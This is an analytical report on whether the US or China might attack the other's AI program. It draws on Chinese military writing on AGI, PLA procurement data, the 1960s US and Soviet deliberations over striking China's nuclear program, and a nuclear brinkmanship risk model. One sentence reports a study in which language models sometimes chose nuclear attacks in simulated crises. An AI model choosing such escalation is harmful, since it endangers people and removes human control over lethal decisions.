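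Chinese doctrine includes what officers call system destruction warfare, which aims to paralyze an enemy by hitting its communications, sensors and command posts. Officers trained in it might see a data center that ran American battle-management software as a target in a war over Taiwan, even if nobody had trained a frontier model there. That would be a reason to attack data centers during a war, but not to start a war over AGI.

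### An army newspaper on AGI and deterrence

The most direct Chinese military writing on AGI is *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), which filled a page of the People's Liberation Army's newspaper, PLA Daily, on January 21, 2025. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng work at China's National Defense University, which trains the most senior commanders. They used the English abbreviation "AGI" throughout, so they almost certainly meant human-level AI rather than general-purpose AI.

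They first consider whether AGI would merely improve existing weapons, and concede that many countries once expected too much of cyberweapons. But they argue that AGI is "entirely different" because it would react faster and know more than people and, above all, speed up science and technology. They expect it to produce swarms of autonomous weapons that are good at attacking and hard to defend against.

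Rong and Hu don't expect AGI to end war. It might reduce the misjudgments that cause some wars, but it might also make leaders overconfident and tempt them into desperate gambles. They write that if AGI gives the attacker an advantage, striking first becomes the best defense, which makes war more likely. American scholars have the same worry about a crisis.

Rong and Hu call a deterrent "ultimate" when it is too powerful to use, as nuclear weapons are under mutually assured destruction. They doubt that AGI would work this way, because nobody has experience of fighting with it and each side could therefore easily overestimate the other. They also argue that AGI weapons would deter an enemy much less if people kept the authority to fire, but that giving machines this authority would let them decide whether people live or die. They cite an American study in which language models sometimes launched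 nuclear attacks in simulated crises, even when their instructions were neutral. Two months before the article appeared, Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Rong and Hu conclude that the first tasks are learning to work with AGI and guarding against an enemy's surprise attack with it. They do not argue that AGI could destroy China's nuclear forces, and they do not suggest attacking anyone's AI program. They also expect AGI weapons to spread easily between countries, more easily than nuclear weapons do. Officers who believed that would have less reason to expect a permanent American monopoly, and that expectation is the one most likely to justify a preventive attack.

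### What the Chinese military is buying

Probasco and two colleagues at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, collected more than 9,000 public PLA requests to companies for AI-related goods and services from 2023 and 2024. They translated the requests with a language model, then read a large share of them and checked the Chinese originals. Their study covers command, communications, intelligence and targeting.

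Many requests were for software that helps officers make decisions, which the PLA sees as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, according to Probasco and colleagues. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft or other airborne devices at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to make convincing fake videos. Many concerned the sea, including requests for AI that could recognize submarines from sonar recordings, because China worries about American submarines in a war over Taiwan. If those methods worked well enough, they might also help China look for American missile submarines.

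Some of the software the PLA requested would inform leaders by collecting news, social media and business data and predicting unrest or political tension. Probasco and colleagues warn that such systems could complicate signaling in a crisis. In a hypothetical case, a system might gather American articles about a think tank's report on bombing Chinese data centers and indicate a rising threat of attack, even though the US government had made no such plan.

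Most of the requests had small budgets, many had deadlines three to six months away, and none was for a major weapons system. This looks like a military trying out useful tools, not a military AGI program. But classified contracts would not appear in the data, and the PLA might leave frontier research to companies, which it already relies on. In CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, firms that reported no state ownership won 764 contracts for AI-related work, more than any other type of supplier. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that the PLA is also adopting language models that anyone can buy. China's generals would therefore see an attack on the country's leading AI companies as an attack on their suppliers.

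### Whether officers speak for the Party

Hu is well established in the PLA. He held the rank of major general and designed its first large computer wargaming system, and Xi personally signed an order commending him. Editors at PLA Daily also check that articles fit the positions of the Party and the military. But they ran this article in a column on future warfare that already had more than 70 installments by April 2023, and the article consists mostly of questions. It led to no visible series of similar articles, and PLA writers have since concentrated on practical matters such as using DeepSeek's models.

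CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 by officers, defense engineers and academics. They generally saw AI as a rare chance to catch up with the United States or overtake it, but many thought the PLA was still behind. Officers and engineers have reason to emphasize both the opportunity and the gap, because both justify spending more on their work. Their articles are poor evidence of what Xi would fight over, though they are good evidence of what the PLA wants to build.

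Xi also keeps his generals under tight political control. At the July 2026 study session, he demanded more political loyalty and the Party's "absolute leadership" over the armed forces. In October 2025, the Party expelled He Weidong, one of the country's highest-ranking officers, for corruption. Generals who fear the same fate may hesitate to tell Xi that an American breakthrough is less dangerous than he thinks, or that a strike he wants would fail.

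### Scholars and company founders

Most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, according to an article in The Wire China. They regard today's large models as a promising step, but probably not enough to reach it. According to American Affairs, some Chinese researchers expect more from robots and self-driving cars that learn by acting in the physical world, but the most influential view in China is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. A country can build power stations late and still use electricity well, so people who hold this view have less reason to fear coming second. The view also fits the fast-follower strategy that some American analysts expect of China.

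Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, wrote before Trump's visit to Beijing that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominates many American policy discussions. She wanted the two governments to cooperate instead. Scholars like her meet foreigners often and have good reason to present China as the calmer party, but the advisers' doubts about large models also appear in Chinese technical debates not meant for Washington.

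Company founders are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said that its goal is AGI, and Zhang Peng, the head of the AI company Zhipu, has described his company's purpose similarly. But they lack the computing power to match that ambition. In January 2026, Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, acknowledged that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones.

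### Not racing, or not saying so

In April 2026, Kyle Chan told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes China as competing instead to make models more efficient, get more people to use them and put them into machines. It does so partly because Chinese companies are short of chips and capital. A government that can't win one race has good reason to say it prefers others, and that preference might change if the shortage ended.

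Johnson (2025) takes the opposite view in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. He argues that the Party has made AGI a top-priority project and that success would close the gap with American companies. Much of his evidence consists of official uses of a Chinese term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and critics say the second meaning fits better. His best example is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city government and the science ministry. The institute shows that the state funds some AGI research, but it does not amount to a national crash program.

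China could also be hiding a larger effort. In a 2025 paper, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little sign of a state AGI program but acknowledged that he could not see into the defense sector. China has concealed strategic projects before. It never announced the hundreds of missile silos it began building in its deserts, and outside researchers found them in commercial satellite images in 2021.

Official silence about AGI is weak evidence about whether China is secretly racing to build it. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it is. Chinese officials would say little about AGI perhaps 80 percent of the time if China were secretly racing, and 95 percent of the time if it weren't racing. Their silence should then lower the outsider's estimate only to about 27 percent.

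China's chip policy is more informative. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an AI chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. A government that expected AGI to decide its fate within a few years would probably want every useful chip it could get. The order makes more sense if leaders cared more about ending their dependence on American suppliers than about gaining a few months. This evidence is imperfect, because the chip was fairly weak and Beijing may have wanted to bargain for better ones.

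The silos also suggest that China could not hide an AI program big enough to overtake American laboratories for long, because satellite images would show the data centers.

Chinese leaders have previously changed course quickly after a foreign breakthrough. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company Google DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of Go, a board game played in China for more than 2,000 years. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and PLA officers began to write about what a machine with AlphaGo's abilities could do in command of an army.

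## American and Soviet plans to strike China's nuclear program, 1963–1969

The closest parallels to a strike on a rival's AI program are two attacks on China's nuclear program that never took place. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb. In 1969, when China had a few bombs, Soviet officials hinted that they might attack the program. Both governments feared what a hostile country would do with a new technology, and both had bombers that could have reached the facilities.

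### Kennedy's alarm

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs American planning from declassified documents. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy considered a nuclear China intolerable and wanted to be ready to act unless China gave up its program. Kennedy expected China to be America's main antagonist from the late 1960s on and feared for the American position in Asia.

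Nobody in his government had yet studied in detail what a Chinese bomb would change. American intelligence on the program was also poor. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63, July 24* (1963) drew on many new aerial photographs but admitted to substantial gaps. It assumed that China would fuel its first bomb with plutonium, as the other nuclear powers had, and it mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. Officials also thought the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was far from complete, when it was only months from producing bomb fuel. A raid on the supposed reactor at Baotou would have left Lanzhou untouched.

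### The approach to Khrushchev

Kennedy hoped the Soviet Union would help stop China's nuclear program. It had cut off its aid to the program, and the two communist governments were quarreling openly. Averell Harriman, a senior American diplomat, suggested to Kennedy that once the superpowers had agreed to ban nuclear tests, they could jointly force China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary".

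In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to make China accept a test ban, from propaganda to a blockade, air attacks and using a tactical nuclear weapon. Their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, called overt force unrealistic, mainly because China might retaliate and could break any promise it made under pressure. But the Chiefs thought Soviet cooperation might determine whether air strikes led to escalation or to a quick Chinese retreat.

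On July 15, Kennedy instructed Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate the test ban, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's program or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said that China would show more restraint once it had nuclear weapons, because whoever lacked them shouted the loudest. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman reported that he had used talk of nuclear proliferation to "hammer away at China" and that the Soviets had dismissed the subject several times.

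Two months after Khrushchev refused, the State Department intelligence memo *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability* (Hughes, 1963) concluded that Soviet leaders clearly opposed a Chinese bomb. But Khrushchev claimed to lead the world's communists, and news that he was plotting with the United States against a communist country would have badly damaged that claim.

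Historians disagree about what Kennedy meant by "action". Burr and Richelson think it included military force. Lawrence Freedman thinks Kennedy had nothing specific in mind and was not pressing for a strike. Bundy wrote in 1988 that the discussions had been only talk. But the arms control official William Foster remembered Kennedy musing about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the facilities. Glenn Seaborg, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, mentioned an "accidental drop" in his diary account of a White House meeting in June 1963. The government left that passage out of its published record, according to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

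Bundy's account is hard to accept because the planning continued after Khrushchev refused. On July 31 a Pentagon official asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to set back the Chinese program with conventional bombs. They finished one in December, but it needed so many flights that they also proposed studying a nuclear attack. In September, Kennedy and his advisers had discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou without the Chinese shooting down their planes. He didn't want to repeat the Bay of Pigs, the failed CIA-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The planning shows serious interest in an attack, but not that Kennedy had decided on one before his assassination in November.

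### Robert Johnson's two studies

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's policy planning staff, wrote the analysis that Kennedy had lacked. He concluded in an October 1963 study that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China and China could not do the same in return. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), he thought that even intercontinental missiles would not remove this "basic asymmetry". He expected China to stay cautious and to value its bomb mainly for prestige and deterring an attack on its territory. He was more worried that frightened neighbors would move closer to China, but he thought the United States could prevent this by reassuring them.

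In April 1964, Robert Johnson finished a second study, on whether to attack. He considered four methods and found a serious problem with each:

- An American air attack would take too many flights to destroy the targets completely.
- Taiwan's air force could not do the job alone, and the United States could not hide its help.
- Sabotage by agents inside China was impractical, because the United States had no suitable agents there.
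- A team of 100 saboteurs from Taiwan could badly damage a facility but not destroy it, and hitting several sites at once would be difficult.

Any attack might also miss sites that American intelligence had not found. Even a successful attack would delay the program by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with better air defenses. China might respond by attacking Taiwan or American bases in Asia. Robert Johnson thought destroying the program would remove India's most immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps Japan's too, but he didn't think the Chinese threat was serious enough to justify high military risks or political damage. Rostow (1964) sent the White House a cover note, *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, that described the paper as the broad consensus of officials from the State Department,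 the Pentagon, the CIA and the arms control agency.

Some officials still disagreed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, Bundy wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, though Burr and Richelson think he might have meant only that he wanted more analysis. George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China. This was a good argument about the long term, but in 1964 China had no missile that could reach an American city.

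### The decision to let China test

By September 1964, satellite photographs showed a test tower at Lop Nur in western China. On September 15, Bundy, the secretaries of state and defense, and the head of the CIA decided to let the test happen rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open bombing the facilities if the United States and China were already fighting, or acting jointly with the Soviet Union. President Lyndon Johnson agreed that day. Ten days later, Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who answered that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either superpower.

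President Johnson had other reasons for caution. He was running for election as the candidate of peace, and he wanted to keep the war in Vietnam from becoming a war with China. He received a short summary of Robert Johnson's conclusions in the spring, but no document shows how much it influenced him.

China exploded its first bomb on October 16 and promised the same day never to use nuclear weapons first. The day before, CIA scientists had predicted a test within six to eight months. Radioactive debris showed that the bomb used uranium, which surprised American officials. Kennedy had feared that China might attack its neighbors once it had the bomb, but it did not. Burr and Richelson judge that the calmer officials at the State Department and the CIA had been far more accurate than Kennedy and Bundy.

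### Fighting on the Soviet border

Five years later, the Soviet Union had become China's most threatening enemy. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) describes how Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on March 2, 1969, on Zhenbao, a tiny uninhabited island in the Ussuri River. Mao wanted to deter the Soviet Union, which had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before and was building up its forces near China. Soviet leaders instead concluded that a country willing to attack a much stronger nuclear power might do anything. The two armies fought on the island again on March 15, with about 2,000 Chinese soldiers against a Soviet force that included at least 50 tanks and armored vehicles.

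Gerson finds little sign that either country's nuclear weapons influenced China's decision to attack on March 2. This finding counts against nuclear revolution theorists' claim that fear of escalation keeps nuclear powers from fighting even small battles.

The Soviet Union then combined offers of talks with nuclear threats. In Mandarin radio broadcasts, it reminded listeners that its nuclear missiles had almost unlimited range and that China had nothing similar, and afterward it denied making any threats. Chinese leaders took little notice. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao, the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. In June, Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practiced attacks on Chinese nuclear facilities. On August 13, Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers on the border of Xinjiang, in China's far west.

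### A question over lunch

On August 18, 1969, Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, had lunch with William Stearman of the State Department and asked what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Stearman replied that the United States would be very concerned but would want to stay out of the conflict. Soviet officials put similar questions to the communist parties of Australia, Finland and Italy.

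Secretary of State William Rogers told President Richard Nixon that the chance of a Soviet strike was "substantially less than fifty-fifty" and that a diplomat of Davydov's rank was unlikely to know of such a plan. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, took the possibility more seriously. In late August, American intelligence noticed that the Soviet air force in the Far East had stopped flying, a possible sign that it was preparing an attack.

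The Nixon administration decided to stay neutral, although Kissinger wanted to lean toward China. Openly supporting China would have wrecked relations with the Soviet Union, while openly supporting the Soviets might have encouraged them to attack. A Chinese magazine claimed in 2010 that Kissinger had threatened nuclear retaliation against more than 130 Soviet cities and bases. Gerson found nothing in the available archives to support this claim, which fits badly with the internal American debate.

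### Fear in Beijing

On August 27 the head of the CIA, Richard Helms, told reporters that the Soviet Union had been asking communist governments in Eastern Europe about an attack on China's nuclear program. Chinese leaders immediately began organizing evacuations from the cities and told people to dig air-raid shelters. The leaders had dismissed public threats in March, but Gerson thinks they reasoned that a government would not discuss an attack with foreigners unless it was serious.

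China also agreed to talk. Kosygin met the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport on September 11. Zhou warned him that China would treat an attack on its nuclear bases as war and "would fight to the bitter end". He was threatening a long ground war because a nuclear threat would have been weak. The CIA estimated that China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a few bombers, which a Soviet first strike might have destroyed.

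The meeting calmed Chinese leaders only briefly. When they studied the minutes, they noticed that Kosygin had never ruled out a nuclear strike. They expected an attack on October 1, China's national day, and when it didn't come, they became more convinced that it soon would. Mao and other leaders left Beijing in mid-October because they feared that the plane bringing the Soviet negotiators might carry nuclear weapons.

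On October 18 the defense minister, Lin Biao, ordered China's nuclear forces to prepare for launch without asking Mao first. The order covered a type of missile that China had not yet put into service, so Lin evidently didn't know exactly which weapons he had. This was the only time China has put its nuclear forces on full alert, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023). The Soviet plane landed without incident, and talks began on October 20.

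### Whether the Soviet Union meant it

Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that Defense Minister Andrei Grechko had wanted to end the Chinese threat forever with a massive nuclear attack. According to Shevchenko, another senior officer, Nikolai Ogarkov, answered that this would mean world war, and that after a smaller attack China, a huge country, would keep fighting. The Hoover Institution also describes Soviet leaders as seriously considering a nuclear strike.

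Gerson disagrees. He thinks Soviet planners probably examined a nuclear strike as one option among many, but he finds no evidence that Soviet leaders came close to ordering one. In his view, they made the threats to bring China to the negotiating table. An American intelligence estimate from 1971 reached the same conclusion. Gerson thinks the Soviets more likely gave serious thought to a conventional air attack, which the CIA rated as their most attractive military option.

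Soviet behavior fits coercion better than a decision to attack. Soviet leaders kept offering talks while they made threats, and they did not attack after China accepted. But they would have moved bombers and questioned foreigners whether they were bluffing or undecided, so only more documents from the Soviet archives could settle the matter. Downes and Glaser count 1969 among the few cases in which nuclear compellence plausibly worked, but the threats only got China to negotiate, and the two countries took decades to settle the border.

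### Why neither country attacked

Both governments doubted that an attack would stop China's nuclear program for long. American officials did not know where all the facilities were. State Department analysts thought the Soviet Union could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, and that China could rebuild.

Both governments also feared a wider war. The United States was worried about Taiwan, Vietnam and its bases in Asia. It also had to consider the Soviet Union, which still had a defense treaty with China. Soviet leaders were less afraid of China's nuclear weapons than of an endless war against its enormous population. The Soviet diplomat Arkady Shevchenko recalled their near panic at the thought of millions of Chinese soldiers crossing the border.

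Each superpower asked about the other's attitude to a strike, and neither found a partner. The lack of a partner probably mattered more to the United States, because the Joint Chiefs thought Soviet help could prevent escalation. It explains Soviet restraint much less well, because the Soviet Union needed only American neutrality, which it more or less had.

American officials became less worried about a Chinese bomb after studying the danger, because Robert Johnson's work gave them reasons to think the United States could tolerate one. Soviet leaders are not known to have been reassured in the same way. They had more to fear in 1969 than in 1964, because China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and then attacked Soviet troops. They may have held back because talks gave them enough of what they wanted.

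States don't always hold back from attacking a nuclear program they fear. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and it later attacked Iran's program together with the United States. These countries, like China in early 1964, had no nuclear weapons. But China was far larger and could have fought a long war that the attacker would have struggled to end.

### What the cases suggest about AI

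The table compares the two cases with a possible strike by the United States or China on the other's AI program.

| | United States, 1964 | Soviet Union, 1969 | Strike on an AI program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's nuclear weapons | None | A few missiles and bombers | Hundreds or thousands of warheads |
| What the attacker fears | Less influence in Asia and more nuclear states | A hostile neighbor with a growing arsenal | Possibly the loss of its deterrent or independence |
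| What a successful strike gains | Four or five years | Time until China rebuilds | Unknown, perhaps months or years |
| Most likely retaliation | Attacks on Taiwan or American bases | A long ground war | Anything from sabotage to nuclear war |

The two cases support the view that a nuclear power would hesitate to strike another's AI program. President Johnson declined to attack China when it could not have hit any American city with a nuclear weapon. Soviet leaders held back when China had almost no chance of doing serious nuclear damage after a first strike. An American president considering a strike on Chinese data centers today would face about 620 warheads, and a Chinese leader considering a strike on American ones would face several thousand. If doubts about success and fear of a wider war were enough to prevent an attack in the 1960s, they should weigh more heavily now.

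The analogy's weakness is the difference in stakes. Neither superpower expected China's bomb to end its own power, because American and Soviet missiles would work just as well after China had missiles too. A leader who expected a rival's superintelligence to end their country's power would have a much stronger motive to attack than anyone had in 1964.

The earlier inequality for the decision to strike shows how much this matters. Suppose nuclear war again counts as a loss of 100, and a president in 1964 thought that a strike had a 50 percent chance of working and that a Chinese bomb would be a loss of 4. The expected benefit of a strike is 2. If the political and military losses from a strike, apart from nuclear war, are also 2, the president should accept no risk of nuclear war. Now suppose an equally cautious leader sees a 50 percent chance that a rival's AI will cause a loss of 60. With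 the same chance of success and the same other losses, the expected benefit is 15 and the leader would accept up to a 13 percent risk of nuclear war. The first leader's restraint is therefore weak evidence of what the second would do.

Kennedy's alarm complicates this contrast. He also used the word "intolerable", and he was wrong about what China would do with its bomb. Leaders terrified of a rival's AI could be making the same mistake, and a careful study might calm them, as Robert Johnson's seems to have calmed some officials. But Johnson was writing 18 years after Hiroshima and could draw on what the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had done with their bombs, while nobody could study superintelligence this way before the first one existed.

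The American intelligence failures apply more directly to AI. Analysts could photograph Baotou and Lanzhou, much as they can photograph data centers today, but they misunderstood what was happening inside. They were wrong about the bomb's fuel and then about the date of the first test, even though their own country had already built the same technology. Advances in AI algorithms would be even harder to see from outside.

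The 1969 crisis is also a warning for MAIM, which depends on rivals believing that others would sabotage their AI programs. China ignored the Soviet threats until it believed them. It then agreed to negotiate, but moved its leaders out of the capital and prepared its nuclear missiles for launch two days before the talks began. Gerson points out that the Soviet Union could have mistaken those preparations for a coming attack and struck first. China had so few missiles in 1969 that an alert was fairly easy to miss. If American officials now asked their allies how they would react to the bombing of Chinese data centers, and the question leaked to the press, China could put hundreds of missiles on alert.

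## Which side would run the greater nuclear risk

In 1969 the Soviet Union had far more nuclear weapons than China, but its threats gained it little more than a round of talks. Strategists explain such results partly by resolve, which is how much risk a government will accept for a given stake. In a confrontation over AI, the leading and trailing countries would have different things at stake, so they might accept different levels of risk.

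### Bargaining with a shared danger

Two countries that can each destroy the other can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose. But either can make war more likely by blockading a coast or sending up bombers, since a pilot may get lost or a commander may panic. Brinkmanship is bargaining by raising this shared risk until one side gives way. Schelling compared it to two climbers roped together near a cliff. Neither would jump, but on loose ground one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge.

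Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003) defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of a nuclear strike it would run to prevail. The balance of resolve is how the two sides' resolve compares. In Powell's model, no crisis occurs if both sides know which is more resolute, because the less resolute state would eventually have to back down and gains nothing by running a risk first. Crises occur when each side thinks it may be the more resolute.

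### The critical-risk calculation

Let W be the value a government puts on prevailing, Y the value of yielding and X the value of nuclear war. If it stands firm, it gets X with probability p and W otherwise. Standing firm is better than yielding as long as p is below

(W − Y) / (W − X)

This threshold is called the government's critical risk. With W = 0 and X = −100, a state that values yielding at −40 accepts up to a 40 percent chance of nuclear war, and one that values it at −20 accepts up to 20 percent.

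A leader's beliefs about AI affect Y, the value of yielding. Suppose total defeat by a rival's AI would be worth −95 and an ordinary second place −10. A leader who sees a 5 percent chance that yielding would mean total defeat values yielding at about −14 and accepts up to a 14 percent risk of nuclear war. The limit rises to about 36 percent if the chance of total defeat is 30 percent, to 78 percent if it is 80 percent, and to 95 percent if total defeat is certain.

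These limits are ceilings, because the formula assumes that the rival gives way unless war breaks out, which no leader can count on. If the state that values yielding at −40 thinks the rival has only an even chance of giving way, and expects to yield itself if the rival doesn't, its limit drops from 40 to 25 percent. In one of Powell's examples, a state with a resolve of 10 percent runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent, because holding out longer adds danger and only slightly improves its chance of winning.

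### Four governments

The table applies the formula to four governments. The values are invented, on a scale where 0 is a leading country's present position and −100 is nuclear war.

| Government | Prevailing (W) | Yielding (Y) | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader protecting its AI program | 0 | −40 | 40% |
| Leader preserving an AGI monopoly | 0 | −15 | 15% |
| Laggard facing eclipse | −10 | −60 | 56% |
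| Russia | −30 | −50 | 29% |

The first leader would have to give up its program or let it be destroyed. The second would lose only its monopoly and would still have AGI. The laggard is worse off than either even if it prevails, because stopping its rival only keeps it a close second. It has the highest critical risk because it expects yielding to be so bad. If it valued yielding at −25, its critical risk would be 17 percent. China, which already tolerates second place, is probably closer to that figure today.

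Critical risk measures how much risk a state would tolerate, and even a cautious state may attack if it thinks the attack is nearly safe. The monopolist's low figure is therefore consistent with the finding by Burdette and Demelash that a state is more likely to attack to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. For example, a monopolist might strike because it believes its AGI could disable the rival's program with a 2 percent chance of war, while the laggard might hold back because it sees a 60 percent chance of war in attacking a stronger opponent.

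Russia has a usable stockpile of about 4,400 warheads and little prospect of leading in AI. President Vladimir Putin publicly told students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would become the ruler of the world. Nuclear weapons are Russia's main claim to being a great power, and an AI system that could find its launchers or stop its missiles would take that claim away.

Russia has little to gain by winning. If it stopped the American program, China would still be ahead, and if it attacked China's program too, it would lose its most important partner. Prevailing is therefore worth only −30 in the table. If Russia could stop both programs at once, prevailing might be worth −10 and its critical risk would rise to 44 percent. Russia can also use Chinese AI, which makes falling behind less damaging. It is therefore most likely to run a large nuclear risk if it believes its deterrent is about to fail,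 and much less likely to do so over second or third place in AI.

### Why the laggard might accept more

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people make risky choices. In one experiment, they asked people to choose between a certain loss of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble is worse on average, but 92 percent chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80 percent took the certain 3,000. People facing a sure loss will often gamble to avoid it, and a lagging state that expects its rival to far surpass it may see yielding as a sure loss.

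The theory also includes loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss roughly twice the weight of an equal gain. Suppose one state is defending something worth 40, another is trying to take it, and nuclear war is worth −100 to both. The defender's critical risk is 40 percent and the challenger's is 40/140, or 29 percent. If losses count double, the defender's figure doesn't change, because yielding and war both become twice as bad. The challenger's drops to 40/240, or 17 percent.

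This suggests that the greater risk would come from whichever government thinks it is losing something, which isn't always the one behind. An American president watching a lead disappear would also face a loss, while a Chinese leader used to second place might regard catching up as a gain. The experiments also involved small sums and stated odds, so they are weak evidence of what anyone would do with a country's cities at stake.

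Japan in 1941 is the classic case of a weaker state choosing a desperate war. After the American oil embargo, it had fuel for perhaps two years. Its leaders could get the oil back by withdrawing from China, which they thought would ruin Japan as a great power, or fight a country that produced roughly ten times as much steel. In September the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, compared Japan to a sick man who would slowly weaken without a dangerous operation that might save him. Hideki Tojo, the war minister, told the prime minister that a man sometimes has to jump off a temple terrace with his eyes shut.

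Mueller's comparison of Japan with a China facing defeat in AI has limits. Japan's leaders hoped for a limited war and a negotiated peace, and nobody could destroy their cities within an hour. They could also estimate when their oil would run out. A country behind in AI can't measure how long it has left, and it can copy its rival's models, which Japan couldn't do with oil. The Soviet Union declined even further than Japan's leaders had feared their own country would, but Soviet leaders did not start a war to stop the decline, even though they had nuclear weapons.

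Third, Mueller argues in the Perry World House volume that a state losing the race might welcome an exchange of attacks on AI programs, which he likens to trading "its rook for an opponent's queen". He adds that a threat to escalate beyond such an exchange may be harder to believe than a threat to reply in kind.

The trade is less attractive than the chess image suggests. Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power and the laggard 40. If the laggard gives up 30 units to destroy 60, it ends with 10 against the leader's 40, and the leader's advantage has grown from 2.5 to 1 to 4 to 1. The laggard gains ground only if the leader loses a larger share of its computing power than the laggard does. If the leader lost 80 percent and the laggard 50 percent, for example, both would have 20 units left. A laggard would therefore need a very large attack to make the exchange worthwhile, and large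 attacks are the most likely to bring a nuclear response.

### Why the leader might accept more

The country leading in AI has more to lose from a successful attack, because its companies own more data centers and its economy and armed forces probably depend more heavily on AI. This gives it a stronger reason not to yield, but a rich and comfortable country also has more to lose in a nuclear war, so the two effects partly cancel out.

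If the leader is the United States, it also has the better nuclear forces, with about 3,700 usable warheads to China's 620. By Kroenig's reasoning, it would suffer less in a war and so could tolerate more risk. In a roundtable on Kroenig's book from H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum on international security, Charles Glaser objects that the book doesn't overcome the older argument that nuclear superiority matters little when each side can destroy the other.

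The formula supports Glaser unless the advantage is enormous. If both states value yielding at −40, and one values nuclear war at −90 and the other at −100, their critical risks are 44 and 40 percent. Kennedy said something similar on the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, while his advisers were discussing whether the missiles in Cuba made any difference: "They've got enough to blow us up now anyway."

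AI could make the difference larger by improving missile defense. Suppose the leader's defenses had a 50 percent chance of stopping a nuclear attack completely. The expected loss from war would fall to 50, and the critical risk would double from 40 to 80 percent. But if the leader then ran the full 80 percent risk of war, it would have a 40 percent chance of being hit, the same as before. Powell concludes that American missile defenses against smaller nuclear states would probably make a nuclear explosion in the United States more likely, unless the defenses were extremely effective, because American leaders would press their demands harder.

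### When the homeland is struck

A government whose territory is attacked has a much stronger reason to stand firm, because citizens have died and giving way may invite further attacks. Suppose a leader values giving up its AI lead at −30, and an attack on its soil makes yielding worse by another 25. Its critical risk then rises from 30 to 55 percent. A laggard with a critical risk of 50 percent would be more resolute than the leader before striking it, but less resolute afterward.

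Schelling thought threats to defend the homeland were easier to believe than any others, but he called this a "very tentative" approximation in a passage that Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* reprints. Russia's conventional responses to Ukrainian strikes on its territory show why he was cautious. The defender's advantage in credibility also weakens once the strike is over, because the attacker already has what it wanted and a nuclear threat can't rebuild the data centers, though it can prevent another strike.

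When two countries are only months apart in AI, being attacked probably affects a country's resolve more than being ahead or behind. If the United States or China struck the other's data centers, the attack would strengthen the victim's resolve, so both have a reason to prefer sabotage that nobody can trace.

### Who has prevailed in nuclear crises

The historical record is of little help in deciding whether the leader or the laggard would win. Kroenig found that the side with more nuclear weapons tends to win, but he also found some support for the idea that political stakes matter. Other scholars dispute the first result. Higgins and colleagues call it "extremely unrobust", meaning that it disappears under other reasonable ways of coding and modeling the cases.

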